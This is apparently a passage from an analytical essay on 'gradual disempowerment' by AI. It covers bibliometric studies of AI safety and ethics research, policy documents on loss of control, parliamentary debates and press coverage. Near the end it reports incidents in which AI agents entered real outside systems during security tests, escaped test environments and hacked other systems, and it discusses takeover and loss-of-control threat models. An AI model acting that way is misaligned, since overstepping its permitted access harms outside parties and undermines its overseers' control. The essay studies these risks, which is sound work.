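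A remedy Davidson suggested shows the practical difference. The state would use AI taxes to give everyone some money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would have an income that did not depend on each year's budget, which would help against power concentration. The remedy would not help if the AI systems managing the investments gradually stopped serving their owners. A government that no longer needed its citizens could also still take the money back.

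## Whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers have moved closer

If gradual disempowerment connects AI safety with AI ethics, researchers from the two fields should start writing papers together and answering each other's arguments. Two studies measured how much they did this before the idea had much time to spread. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied whether papers in one field discuss the other.

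### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general. The other three are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They searched the papers for 216 keywords, then used a language model to discard those on other subjects, which left 6,442.

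Roytburg and Miller used the same keywords to sort the papers. A paper that matched only safety terms, such as "reward hacking", counted as pure safety, and one that matched only ethics terms, such as "disparate impact", counted as pure ethics. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They then sorted the authors by the keywords in all their papers, dropped those with only one paper, and linked those who had written papers together.

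Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency to work with people like oneself, as the share of links that join two people from the same field. It came to 83.1%. They used two tests to see whether chance could explain this. In one, they kept the network as it was and randomly reassigned the safety and ethics labels a thousand times. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but randomly changed whom the links went to. Homophily as high as the real network's was very unlikely in either test, so chance does not explain the separation.

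However, Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as the share of collaborations that stay within one field, but it appears to leave out mixed authors, who make up 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' links and 68.2% of ethics authors' links stay within their field. For every link between the fields, that makes about 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics, so 4.91 of every 5.91 links, or 83.1%, stay within a field. This calculation works only if links to mixed authors are excluded.

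So the result shows that specialists mostly write with others in their own field, but it does not describe the other half of the network. The mixed authors aren't necessarily connecting the two fields, since someone who wrote one paper about jailbreaking and hate speech would match a keyword from each list.

The study's other well-known result is weaker. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results are for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors account for 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety author to an ethics author. When the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random, the top 5% still account for 86.4%. The concentration therefore has little to do with the division between safety and ethics, because a few prolific people connect the whole network.

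Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection is fragile, because it weakens when they remove the best-connected authors. But it weakens about as much in the networks with random labels.

Their measure of distance is more informative. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author are within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are that close, so by this measure ethics authors are no further from safety authors than from one another. Safety authors form a tighter group, with 23.6% of pairs within five links.

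### Whether papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the papers themselves, because people can argue with a field without co-authoring papers with anyone in it. The 3,555 papers they examined include everything from FAccT and AIES, plus safety papers from an earlier collection and from the websites of 35 organisations and individual researchers. Unlike Roytburg and Miller, they included preprints.

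A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales, engagement and integration. Engagement is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. Integration is how far it brings the two fields' concerns together, and a paper has to identify a problem the two fields share to score 3. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted scores of 3 and 4 as high, then defined four modes of engagement by whether a paper scored high or low on each scale.

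| Mode | What the paper does | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Stays within its own field and mentions the other in passing, if at all | about 96% | about 95% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Covers both fields' concerns without discussing the other field's positions | 24 (1.4%) | 48 (2.7%) |
| Critical bridging | Discusses the other field's positions and connects the two sets of concerns | 21 (1.2%) | 38 (2.1%) |
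| Radical confrontation | Discusses the other field mainly to reject it | 26 (1.5%) | 6 (0.3%) |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers overall. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss what the fields disagree about, but their scoring doesn't require any refusal. A paper about errors in training data counts as disengaged even if its authors have no opinion on the dispute. The 95.4% therefore shows that most research is narrow, as it is in most fields, and doesn't measure hostility.

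One of the coexisting papers came from a project that asked members of the public to deliberate about how a language model should behave, on the premise that developers should not decide this alone. The project combines an ethical concern with an alignment method, but the paper hardly discusses safety researchers' main worries. The bridging papers include Prunkl and Whittlestone's analysis of the near-term/long-term distinction and Stix and Maas's proposal for policies that both sides can support for different reasons. Both are several years older than "Gradual Disempowerment".

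The confrontational papers came mostly from AI ethics. One urged policymakers to ignore "speculative fiction masquerading as expertise", and another argued that AI has to work at all before anyone needs to fear that it will work too well. Safety researchers more often put ethical concerns next to their own without discussing them. They also mention the other field more often, with 40% of safety papers referring to ethics and 25% of ethics papers referring to safety. Of these papers, roughly 5% on each side bridge the two fields, so safety's overall lead in bridging comes largely from mentioning ethics more often.

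The two fields overlap most often on questions of values. About 31% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning and people's preferences, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. Typically, a bridging paper applies a safety method, such as training a model on human judgements, to the question of whose judgements a system should follow. Confrontational papers cover the same subject just as often, but some express doubt that conflicting values can be combined into a single training target.

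Both fields are also concerned with governance, but ethics papers mostly use it to establish who is liable and accountable, while safety papers focus on making systems robust and reliable. Thirteen of the 38 bridging papers from safety discuss public oversight, but only one of the 21 bridging papers from ethics does. Seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers also discuss it. Ethics researchers who care about enforcement may therefore tend to approach AI safety as opponents, though the numbers are small.

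The two fields barely engage with each other on technical robustness. A fifth of the disengaged papers are about making models withstand attacks and unfamiliar inputs, but none of the bridging or confrontational papers are. This is mostly unsurprising, because researchers defending an image classifier have little reason to mention fairness. But the two concerns can conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language had made models biased against marginalised groups.

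These counts rely on a model's scoring, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked by scoring 272 papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was modest at first, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they then read its reasons and changed their own scores if convinced. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the new scores were no longer independent of the model's. The first two kappas are therefore the better guide to how reliably anyone can tell bridging from coexistence.

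The check could also have missed bridging papers. It covered every paper the model had classified in one of the three rare modes, but only 100 of the more than 3,300 classified as disengaged. Even if all 100 were correct, a 3% error rate among the rest would be quite possible. That would add about 100 papers to the 163 in the rare modes. Disengagement would still dominate, but the ratio of bridging to confrontation could change.

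### Common ground on structural risk

Some of the common ground Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found is close to the concerns behind gradual disempowerment. About one in seven papers in each of the rare modes discusses how races between developers or states make safety a collective problem. The papers largely agree that competition undermines precautions. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can make promises to cooperate credible and enforceable. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, like Kulveit and colleagues, also saw this as the hardest part of the remedy.

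This agreement covers only part of the argument in "Gradual Disempowerment". Researchers who agree that skipping safety tests is dangerous may not have considered the danger of replacing people with AI.

The safety of many AI systems together is more specific to gradual disempowerment, and it is the rarest theme in the study. Only six papers that engage with both fields discuss whether individually safe systems could still cause harm by colluding, failing at the same time or failing to coordinate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh illustrate the overlap with two papers. A safety paper argues that aligning single systems is not enough when many interact, and a FAccT paper warns that AI agents built from the same components could share weaknesses.

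Krueger and three others co-wrote both papers, so these are not really two separate groups reaching the same conclusion. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count everything at FAccT as ethics, so a safety researcher who publishes there is counted as an ethics researcher. Publishing there is useful because it puts safety ideas in front of FAccT's audience, but it doesn't show that people who were already working on fairness or accountability have taken up the question.

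Labour is not a main subject for AI ethics researchers, even though it should be the part of gradual disempowerment they recognise most easily. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by the risks they address, the category for job displacement, mass unemployment and wage polarisation came up 15 times and deskilling 9 times, compared with 843 times for bias in automated decisions. Labour economists and unions may recognise the argument about jobs more readily than the average author at FAccT or AIES.

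There is more overlap on power. About 25 of the 163 papers in the rare modes discuss the concentration of AI power, spread fairly evenly over the three modes. Economic destabilisation appears in 14% of bridging papers (only eight papers), compared with 3% in each of the other two modes. Most of this discussion is probably closer to the familiar worry that a few people will control AI than to the claim that everyone could lose control.

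Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also suggest placing present-day bias and future loss of control on one continuum of power asymmetry and lost human agency. The idea builds on Kasirzadeh's work on accumulating risks, and they raise it as an open question for both fields.

Suppose a bank's AI refuses someone a loan and she has no way to appeal. Ten years later, the bank's managers can no longer follow or overrule the AI's lending decisions. The people who are affected by the system but cannot correct it now include managers as well as customers. An ethics researcher who studies appeals and a safety researcher who studies oversight could both work on this bank, and a procedure that lets people reverse the AI's decisions might help with both problems.

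At the beginning of the continuum, the managers have the power, so a court or regulator can order them to reconsider the loan, but by the end such an order may achieve nothing. Researchers who measured only "power asymmetry" could record both situations as the same kind of problem and miss the point at which the usual remedies stop working. To avoid diluting the concern about control, they would also have to measure who can still change the system.

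### Whether the gap is closing

Neither study was mainly about change over time. Roytburg and Miller combined all six years into one network, so their homophily figure doesn't show whether the fields were moving closer or further apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the language of titles and abstracts by year and found that the two fields had become more similar, mainly because safety papers had become more like the typical ethics paper.

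This is the best available evidence that the fields have moved closer, but it has several possible explanations. Safety researchers may have taken up problems that ethics researchers care about. They may instead have adopted the vocabulary while continuing the same work, or moved away from the problems that made their field distinctive, as people worried about dilution believe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh offer another explanation, which is that more researchers now write with AI, making scientific prose more alike.

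None of this can show what "Gradual Disempowerment" changed. Kulveit and colleagues released the preprint in late January 2025, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say they stopped collecting papers on 9 July 2025. Their collection includes some AIES papers from that October, but research takes months to write and review, so few of these could have been a response to the preprint. The study also leaves out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the argument about gradual disempowerment took place.

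Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and the 2025 proceedings of two large machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, so they missed both versions of the paper (*Position* appeared at ICML that year). Including it would have created a different problem. Their ethics keywords include "job automation", "economic displacement" and "power asymmetry", and their safety keywords include "existential risk", "loss of control" and "race to the bottom". A paper about gradual disempowerment would probably match both lists and count as mixed, even if its authors had never worked with an ethics researcher, and many such papers would make the fields appear to be merging.

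Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", an approach that brings social science into safety research, because they found it unclear how it differs from other safety work. That may have excluded some of the work most likely to connect the two fields. Krueger had co-written a research agenda for this approach with Thorburn, one of those who had tried to calm the 2023 dispute. The agenda came out in January 2025, the same month as "Gradual Disempowerment", so their collaboration must have started earlier.

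A better test would use papers from 2026 and later. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have released their data and code, so other researchers could score safety papers that cite Kulveit and colleagues and compare them with similar papers that don't. The framing would appear to be bringing the two fields closer if the citing papers had more co-authors from AI ethics, discussed ethics researchers' positions more often, and received serious replies at FAccT and AIES.

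### Papers and conferences since mid-2025

Without such a comparison, the later evidence consists of individual papers and events, which show that some kinds of connection exist but not how common they are.

One of the clearest examples is *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study of chatbot use that describes how competition could connect harm to individual users with gradual disempowerment. Teams of people and AI may do work that reflects distorted beliefs or values their members don't really hold. If these teams are still more efficient than people working alone, they could take over important work, and the economy and culture would then drift away from human values. This is a shared problem because the same evidence about users matters both to those who want to protect them now and to those who worry about humanity's long-term influence.

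Other writers have applied the idea to their own subjects. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), which cites Kulveit and colleagues and appeared two months after their paper, compares humanity's future to a conservatorship, a legal arrangement in which someone else manages a person's affairs. In its scenario, people would hand decisions to AI because it made better ones, society would come to resist human decision-making, and skills such as critical thinking would decay. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the research priorities of Kulveit and colleagues to armed forces. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment and for long-term studies that could detect a loss of human control before the worst effects occur.

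*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) cites work ranging from labour economics to sociological research on how organisations learn, the kind of borrowing that critics of the original paper wanted. It also cites an AIES article about corporate capitalism, but that is weak evidence of a new exchange with AI ethics, because Kulveit and colleagues had already quoted from an AIES paper on the same subject, and later writers could have found it through them.

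At least some experts who assess AI risks more generally know the term "gradual disempowerment". For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged a long list of risks. In a comment on the loss of human agency, one of them gave gradual disempowerment as a reason for assigning a 10% chance to catastrophe if current practices continue. Another comment on the same risk mentioned millions of interacting AI agents that people would depend on too much to switch off. This concern is close to the neglected question of collective safety, but anonymous comments can't show whether that question is spreading between fields.

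Jedlička shows that outsiders can engage seriously with gradual disempowerment while disagreeing with it. He counts work by Krook and by Ishizaki and Sugiyama among other accounts that share its basic assumption, although some of these focus more on uninterrupted progress towards a technological singularity. His critique would probably score high on both of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scales, because he criticises the scenarios and then uses sociology to improve them. He is a philosopher, so his work links safety to the humanities more than to the FAccT community.

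The two fields have also continued to clash. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which appeared almost a year after the gradual disempowerment paper, dismisses the year's discussion of existential risk as "speculative ideology" and contrasts it with job losses, bias and concentrated computing power. Critics who draw this contrast either don't know of the argument that such harms could add up to an existential risk or don't accept it.

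*Whose Safety?* (2026) is a more recent sign of engagement from researchers concerned with present injustice. It examines anti-Blackness in AI safety and cites FAccT papers on race alongside companies' safety frameworks, a consensus statement on safety research priorities and the International AI Safety Report 2026. In the earlier count, three quarters of ethics papers did not refer to safety. However, researchers need to read the other field's documents whether they go on to bridge the two fields or confront the other one, and a reference list doesn't show which they will do.

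New meetings may help more than individual papers. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has both fields in its name, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see it as an early attempt to build a mixed community. Roytburg and Miller also praised it, but noticed that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics topics in separate tracks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treat parallel tracks that never meet as one sign of coexistence. Roytburg and Miller recommend sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides.

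*The Large-Scale Risks of AI*, a call for abstracts on the philosophers' mailing list PHILOS-L, announced a conference in Leuven for June 2026 on control, governance and ethics. It invited proposals that combine technical controls with lessons from fields such as nuclear safety, as well as papers on how to assign probabilities to events that have never happened and on what political philosophy implies for governing large-scale risks. AI safety and AI ethics researchers both have reason to attend this conference and the meetings on life after human-level AI that some of the gradual disempowerment authors help to organise. Joint papers by people who met at these events would be much better evidence of a connection between the two groups than the programmes are.

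## Whether the framing has reached policymakers

Laws and official statements seldom cite research papers, so the idea of gradual disempowerment could influence them without anyone naming it. Officials could also use similar words for a different worry. To help tell these cases apart, one can ask whether a document contains the term, whether it describes the same process under another name, and whether it leads to a legal duty or a budget.

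By late 2026 the term "gradual disempowerment" had reached a national American broadcaster. Official documents mostly used "loss of control" instead, and the rules attached to that term dealt with single AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that independent experts write for governments, distinguishes two kinds of loss of control. In the "active" kind, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In the "passive" kind, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee properly, or that nobody has an incentive to oversee. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which describes the same two categories, traces the passive kind to factors such as competitive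 pressure and strong trust in AI's decisions. The passive kind covers much of what is meant by gradual disempowerment. This overlap is not evidence that the gradual disempowerment preprint influenced the review, because both came out in January 2025.

The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is a better test because it came out a year after the preprint. It moved passive loss of control to a footnote and devoted the chapter to the active kind, which according to the report requires three things: AI systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Gradual disempowerment does not require the second, since it could happen with AI systems that obey. An official who used the three conditions as a checklist would therefore conclude that gradual disempowerment poses no risk.

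The footnote refers readers to a chapter on human autonomy, which is mostly about individuals. For example, clinicians in one study became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. The writers consider society as a whole only in a paragraph on gaps in the evidence. Citing Kasirzadeh's paper on accumulating risks, they mention that disruptions to individual autonomy could accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold. They call such possibilities "highly speculative".

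A separate chapter on jobs covers competitive pressure to automate and the shift of income from workers to owners of capital, but not whether people who lose their jobs also lose political influence. None of the three chapters uses the term "gradual disempowerment". Together they contain most of the parts of the argument, but they do not connect them.

One reason may be that measurements of deskilling and hiring were available to cite, whereas nobody has measured a whole society losing its influence to AI. Neither edition could create a duty or a budget by itself. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) that the experts make no specific policy recommendations.

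A similar narrowing happened in Singapore. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "passively ceding control" in its definition of loss of control. But it says that assessing the risk depends heavily on assessing AI's ability to undermine control. A test of that ability would miss cases where people hand over control willingly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, still lists loss of control among its priorities for risk assessment. These are research priorities, so they would lead to funding only if funders adopted them.

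### Rules about models that people cannot stop

Legal duties do cover loss of control. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

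Suppose a thousand town councils buy an inexpensive model to decide planning applications, and dismiss their planners. The model follows its instructions, and any council could switch it off, but after a few years none has staff who could take over. Residents who object to a decision find nobody who knows enough to reconsider it. The councils have lost something important, but this is not a loss of control under the code's definition, because the company that built the model can still direct, modify and shut it down.

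The code also requires companies to look for other systemic risks, such as those to democratic processes and those from concentration of power. Companies must consider how many people use a model, how much human oversight there is, and whether a harm would compound or be hard to reverse. A company that wanted to assess gradual disempowerment could find support in these provisions, although the term is not in the code's lists of risks.

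The AI Act makes this unlikely because it defines a "systemic risk" as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Kulveit and colleagues use the word "systemic" for a risk that arises in the systems society depends on, such as the economy and the state, and inexpensive models like the one in the planning example could cause it. The code also reduces some duties for a model that scores no higher on tests than an earlier safe one and raises no new risk scenario. Selling such a model to ten times as many councils would probably not change that assessment.

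The deadlines for reporting serious incidents have the same limitation. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. The planners' dismissal is none of these, and the councils became unable to manage without the model gradually rather than on a particular day.

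American rules also focus mainly on incidents and models. California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have included loss of control in their bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act. Bernie Sanders's proposed ban targets superintelligent systems, so it would not stop companies from replacing people with ordinary ones.

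Apollo Research, the organisation behind the playbook, complains that policymakers have to act without a shared, usable understanding of what "loss of control" means. Researchers use the phrase loosely too. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats human disempowerment as similar to loss of control, but notes that Kulveit and colleagues do not explicitly frame their scenario as "AI loss of control". An official who uses the phrase may therefore never have come across their argument.

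The European Parliament came closer to the framing in November 2026, when it passed a resolution on AI in EU institutions and democratic processes by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. Members agreed that AI should not replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, 2026). This addresses the part of the argument about the state, because officials who stay responsible for decisions keep some influence over them.

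But the same resolution calls for the EU to "scale up European technology" and achieve strategic autonomy in AI. Kulveit and colleagues would see this as the kind of competition between states that pushes people out of decisions. EU data protection law had restricted fully automated decisions about individuals since 2018, so members of the Parliament could object to automated politics without a new theory of AI risk.

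The documents closest to gradual disempowerment create no duties, while those that create duties have a narrower subject.

| Document | Closest idea to gradual disempowerment | Duty or money |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Passive loss of control, in a footnote | None |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | People "passively ceding control" | None directly, but could guide research funders |
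| European Parliament resolution | AI should not replace human political responsibility | None, because the resolution is not a law |
| EU code of practice | People cannot direct, modify or shut down a model | Companies that sign must assess and reduce the risk |
| California Senate Bill 53 | Loss of control as a safety incident | Developers must report incidents |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Loss of control | None unless Congress passes it |

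### Debates in the House of Lords

Members of the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament, discussed AI at least six times between January and June 2026. None of the questions they submitted for these debates used the term "gradual disempowerment", and those expressing the most alarm were about superintelligence.

On 8 January Lord Fairfax asked how the government would keep advanced AI safe and controllable. He cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he called the advent of superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity. The House of Lords Library's briefing for the debate begins with established concerns of AI ethics, such as privacy, bias and misinformation, before it turns to loss of control,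 the fear that had prompted the debate.

Three weeks later Lord Hunt asked about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Hansard records that he thanked ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, for its support. This is unusually direct evidence of how a concern about AI reached Parliament, in this case through people who talk about losing control of superintelligent systems.

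A debate on 5 June about AI's effect on human relationships and society, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had a different tone. The opening speaker quoted the Bible to argue that people have dignity regardless of what they do. Gradual disempowerment is frightening partly because institutions may value people only while they are useful. The speaker's moral belief therefore supports the warning about disempowerment, but the opening speech did not include that warning.

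The government's answers suggest that it would struggle to handle gradual disempowerment. Lord Leong told the Lords in January that existing regulators would apply common principles and tailor oversight to the risks in each sector (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one part of society cause losses in others. Under Lord Leong's approach, a financial regulator could approve automated lending and a media regulator could approve automated news, each for good reasons, but neither would be responsible for the combined effect. Lord Holmes asked in June about the case for a cross-sector AI regulation bill (Hansard). Such a bill could close this gap, though people want one for many other reasons.

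The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, could also look at the combined effect. In Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the government says the institute helps ministers assess and identify potential emerging risks. That description is broad enough to include gradual disempowerment, but it does not show that the institute has spent any money on the subject.

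In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so the committee's recommendation has not yet created any duties. A bill would count as a success for the framing only if it protected people's influence over institutions as well as regulating the models those institutions use.

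### What the press kept and dropped

Newspapers and broadcasters could bring the idea to officials who do not read research papers. The claim they are most likely to lose in retelling it is that the loss of influence could be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this loss could be "effectively irreversible" and would then amount to an existential catastrophe. Without this claim, gradual disempowerment sounds like a problem that a later government could fix.

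The idea had reached two publications that many officials read, the *Economist* and the *Guardian*, in articles that Krueger mentioned. The articles do not show whether those officials learned that the loss might be permanent, or whether any changed a policy as a result.

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) appeared on 19 October, almost 21 months after the preprint. The editors evidently did not expect a general audience to know the idea yet. The full headline adds that this scenario "may be the hardest to stop", and the summary quotes a researcher calling it "a civilization-scale problem". Readers learn from these that the threat is large and hard to prevent, but not that it might be impossible to reverse. That is a separate point, since a government can fail to prevent a recession and still recover from it.

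The CBS article opens with the digital assistants that Meta, Google and OpenAI keep releasing. Supporters say this is the framing's advantage, because readers can start from something they already use. The reporter, Shaun Raviv, held a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that funds news coverage of AI. That makes the article weaker evidence of spontaneous interest among news organisations than if CBS itself had paid him.

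A day later EconoTimes, a much smaller outlet, published *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). Elias Mercer's summary was careful, but it left out irreversibility and existential catastrophe, an important part of the argument. He kept the role of competition, the loss of workers' bargaining power and the possibility that governments would become less responsive to citizens, and he explained that changes in the economy could affect culture and politics.

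Mercer emphasised that Kulveit and colleagues present a scenario with no probability or timetable, and compared it with present evidence. An MIT working group had studied more than 20 companies and found that, where they used AI, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand. The group found no consistent effect on the skills jobs required. The scenario is about what happens when AI no longer needs supervisors, so these findings don't contradict it. But someone who read only this article could reasonably conclude that gradual disempowerment is a question of workplace policy and that there is plenty of time to correct mistakes.

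Mercer dilutes the framing without co-opting it. His summary is fair and he has no obvious agenda, but a civil servant who relied on it would miss the main reason for acting early.

### What drew official attention in autumn 2026

Officials paid far more attention to AI risk in autumn 2026 than at the start of 2025. The gradual disempowerment framing may be one reason, but four other developments are stronger explanations.

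The first to become public was a series of break-ins by AI agents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide what they did. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described recent agents as acting "autonomously and maliciously" and compared them to the rogue AI of doomsday scenarios. It discussed a kill switch as one remedy, but this would not help much if people depended on AI and did not want to switch it off.

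These incidents clearly affected regulators. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The gradual disempowerment paper has no comparable link to an official investigation.

Staff at AI companies also warned the public about extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) covered the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. Public attention to AI risk surged at about this time. These warnings were about AI killing people, and they carried weight partly because the speakers knew the companies from the inside.

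On 30 November Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His wording could cover gradual disempowerment, since people can lose control by handing it over. But the danger he described in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) was a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. His proposed "Manchester Compact" includes human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Human oversight could help keep people involved in institutions if governments applied it to courts and ministries as well as AI laboratories.

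The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a similar warning in November. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) argued that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. This warning, too, is about runaway systems. The ruling party in a one-party state could also find the structural argument awkward, because it concerns what makes a state responsive to its citizens.

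The incidents raised questions about misaligned agents, the staff warned of extinction, and both Burnham and *Qiushi* expressed fear that AI would escape control. None of these concerns relied on the idea that institutions serve people because institutions need them. Some British officials and legislators were already worried about runaway AI before the break-ins, as the MI5 warning and the Lords debate on a moratorium show, and the incidents gave them examples.

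The structural argument may still have influenced someone who advised these officials. Better evidence would be a speech or policy paper that used the argument to justify a proposal, such as keeping human staff in a ministry so that the government continues to depend on its citizens.

This record weakens a common reason for promoting the gradual disempowerment framing, that policymakers will dismiss talk of AI takeover. By the end of 2026, a prime minister and an authoritative Chinese journal were using language close to that of takeover, and peers had debated a moratorium. The record also gives little support to the fear that the newer framing is diluting alignment policy. The duties in the EU code and California's law still concern control of AI models, and legislators have not replaced them with general measures on power or jobs.

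### Policies on jobs that would have come anyway

Government action on AI and employment does not by itself show that policymakers have taken up gradual disempowerment, because governments worried about machines replacing workers long before the paper appeared in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses measures such as retraining, which has had mixed results, slower deployment, and monitoring of wages and hiring. All of these would make sense to someone who expects AI to disrupt work for a few years and has no fear that people will lose political influence, so they would probably have come up without the paper.

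Income support is also a weak sign that policymakers have adopted the framing, because a finance minister may offer it to prevent poverty, win an election or keep consumers spending. The minister would show a more specific concern by asking how people who depend on that income could still put pressure on the state.

Official statistics could provide clearer evidence. A statistics office will count unemployed people regardless of concerns about gradual disempowerment, but it would have much less reason to count how many major corporate decisions AI makes, or how often officials use AI to draft laws, unless somebody was worried about who was in charge. Kulveit and colleagues recommend indicators of this kind. Funding their collection would be a small step, but hard to explain as ordinary labour policy.

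Even with these figures, a government would not know when to act. As EconoTimes noted, Kulveit and colleagues leave open where to set the thresholds and how to judge whether an intervention works. The expert who named gradual disempowerment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also doubted that practical, low-cost controls would do much about it, and expected them only to halve the chance of catastrophe, from 10% to 5%. Rules about escaping models are easier to write because an event can trigger them. In the EU code, for example, a serious breach starts the five-day deadline. A minister who wanted a similar trigger for gradual disempowerment would have to decide how many decisions a ministry could hand to AI before the law required people to take some back.

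## Urgency and credibility

A minister who doesn't know when to act on gradual disempowerment could decide to wait until the problem is clearer. Tom Davidson thinks researchers could wait too. He says this in the same notes where he doubts that rulers would lose power to AI. Someone who rejects those doubts still has to answer his argument for waiting, because gradual disempowerment could be a real risk and still be the wrong one to work on first.

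### Davidson's argument for waiting

Davidson compares gradual disempowerment with AI takeover and with coups by people who use AI. By the time a takeover or a coup is visible, it may be too late to respond, and whoever is seizing power will fight back, so people have to prepare in advance.

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment would give people more time. Once it started, they would understand it much better than anyone does now and could respond more effectively. They could use powerful AI to help, unless it was severely misaligned. If the process threatened to leave everyone powerless, everyone would have an extremely strong reason to stop it. He thinks this suggests putting off work on the problem.

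The point about understanding is a good one, because someone writing rules for social media in 2003 would have missed most of what later went wrong. Rules for an economy run by AI may be just as hard to write in advance.

The point about motivation is weaker, because people can want to stop something and be unable to. As Kulveit and colleagues argue, strikes and the threat to withhold taxes lose their force once the economy and the state no longer need human workers. People could still vote, but if they relied on AI systems to tell them what the government was doing and which candidate would change it, they would also have lost some of their independent judgement.

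Davidson's argument could still hold if voters have powerful AI systems that are truthful and act in their interests. These systems could explain what is happening and help people agree on a remedy. But then waiting is a bet that developers will solve alignment and that ordinary people will get the aligned systems. Davidson himself considered a case where companies know how to make truthful AI but choose not to sell it.

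The disagreement is about timing. At first, people have plenty of leverage but little reason to use it, especially if wages rise before they collapse, as in the simplified model of Kulveit and colleagues. By the time they have strong reason to act, they have lost most of that leverage. Waiting works if there is a period in between when the danger is obvious and institutions still need people. The strikes that Jedlička imagines would happen in that period. Nobody has shown that it would exist or how long it would last.

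Even if it did, some work would be hard to postpone. A government that starts counting AI-made decisions in 2032 will struggle to reconstruct how many decisions its officials made in 2026, so it won't know how much decision-making has shifted from officials to AI. Davidson's argument is more convincing about detailed remedies than about measurement.

### How slow "gradual" is

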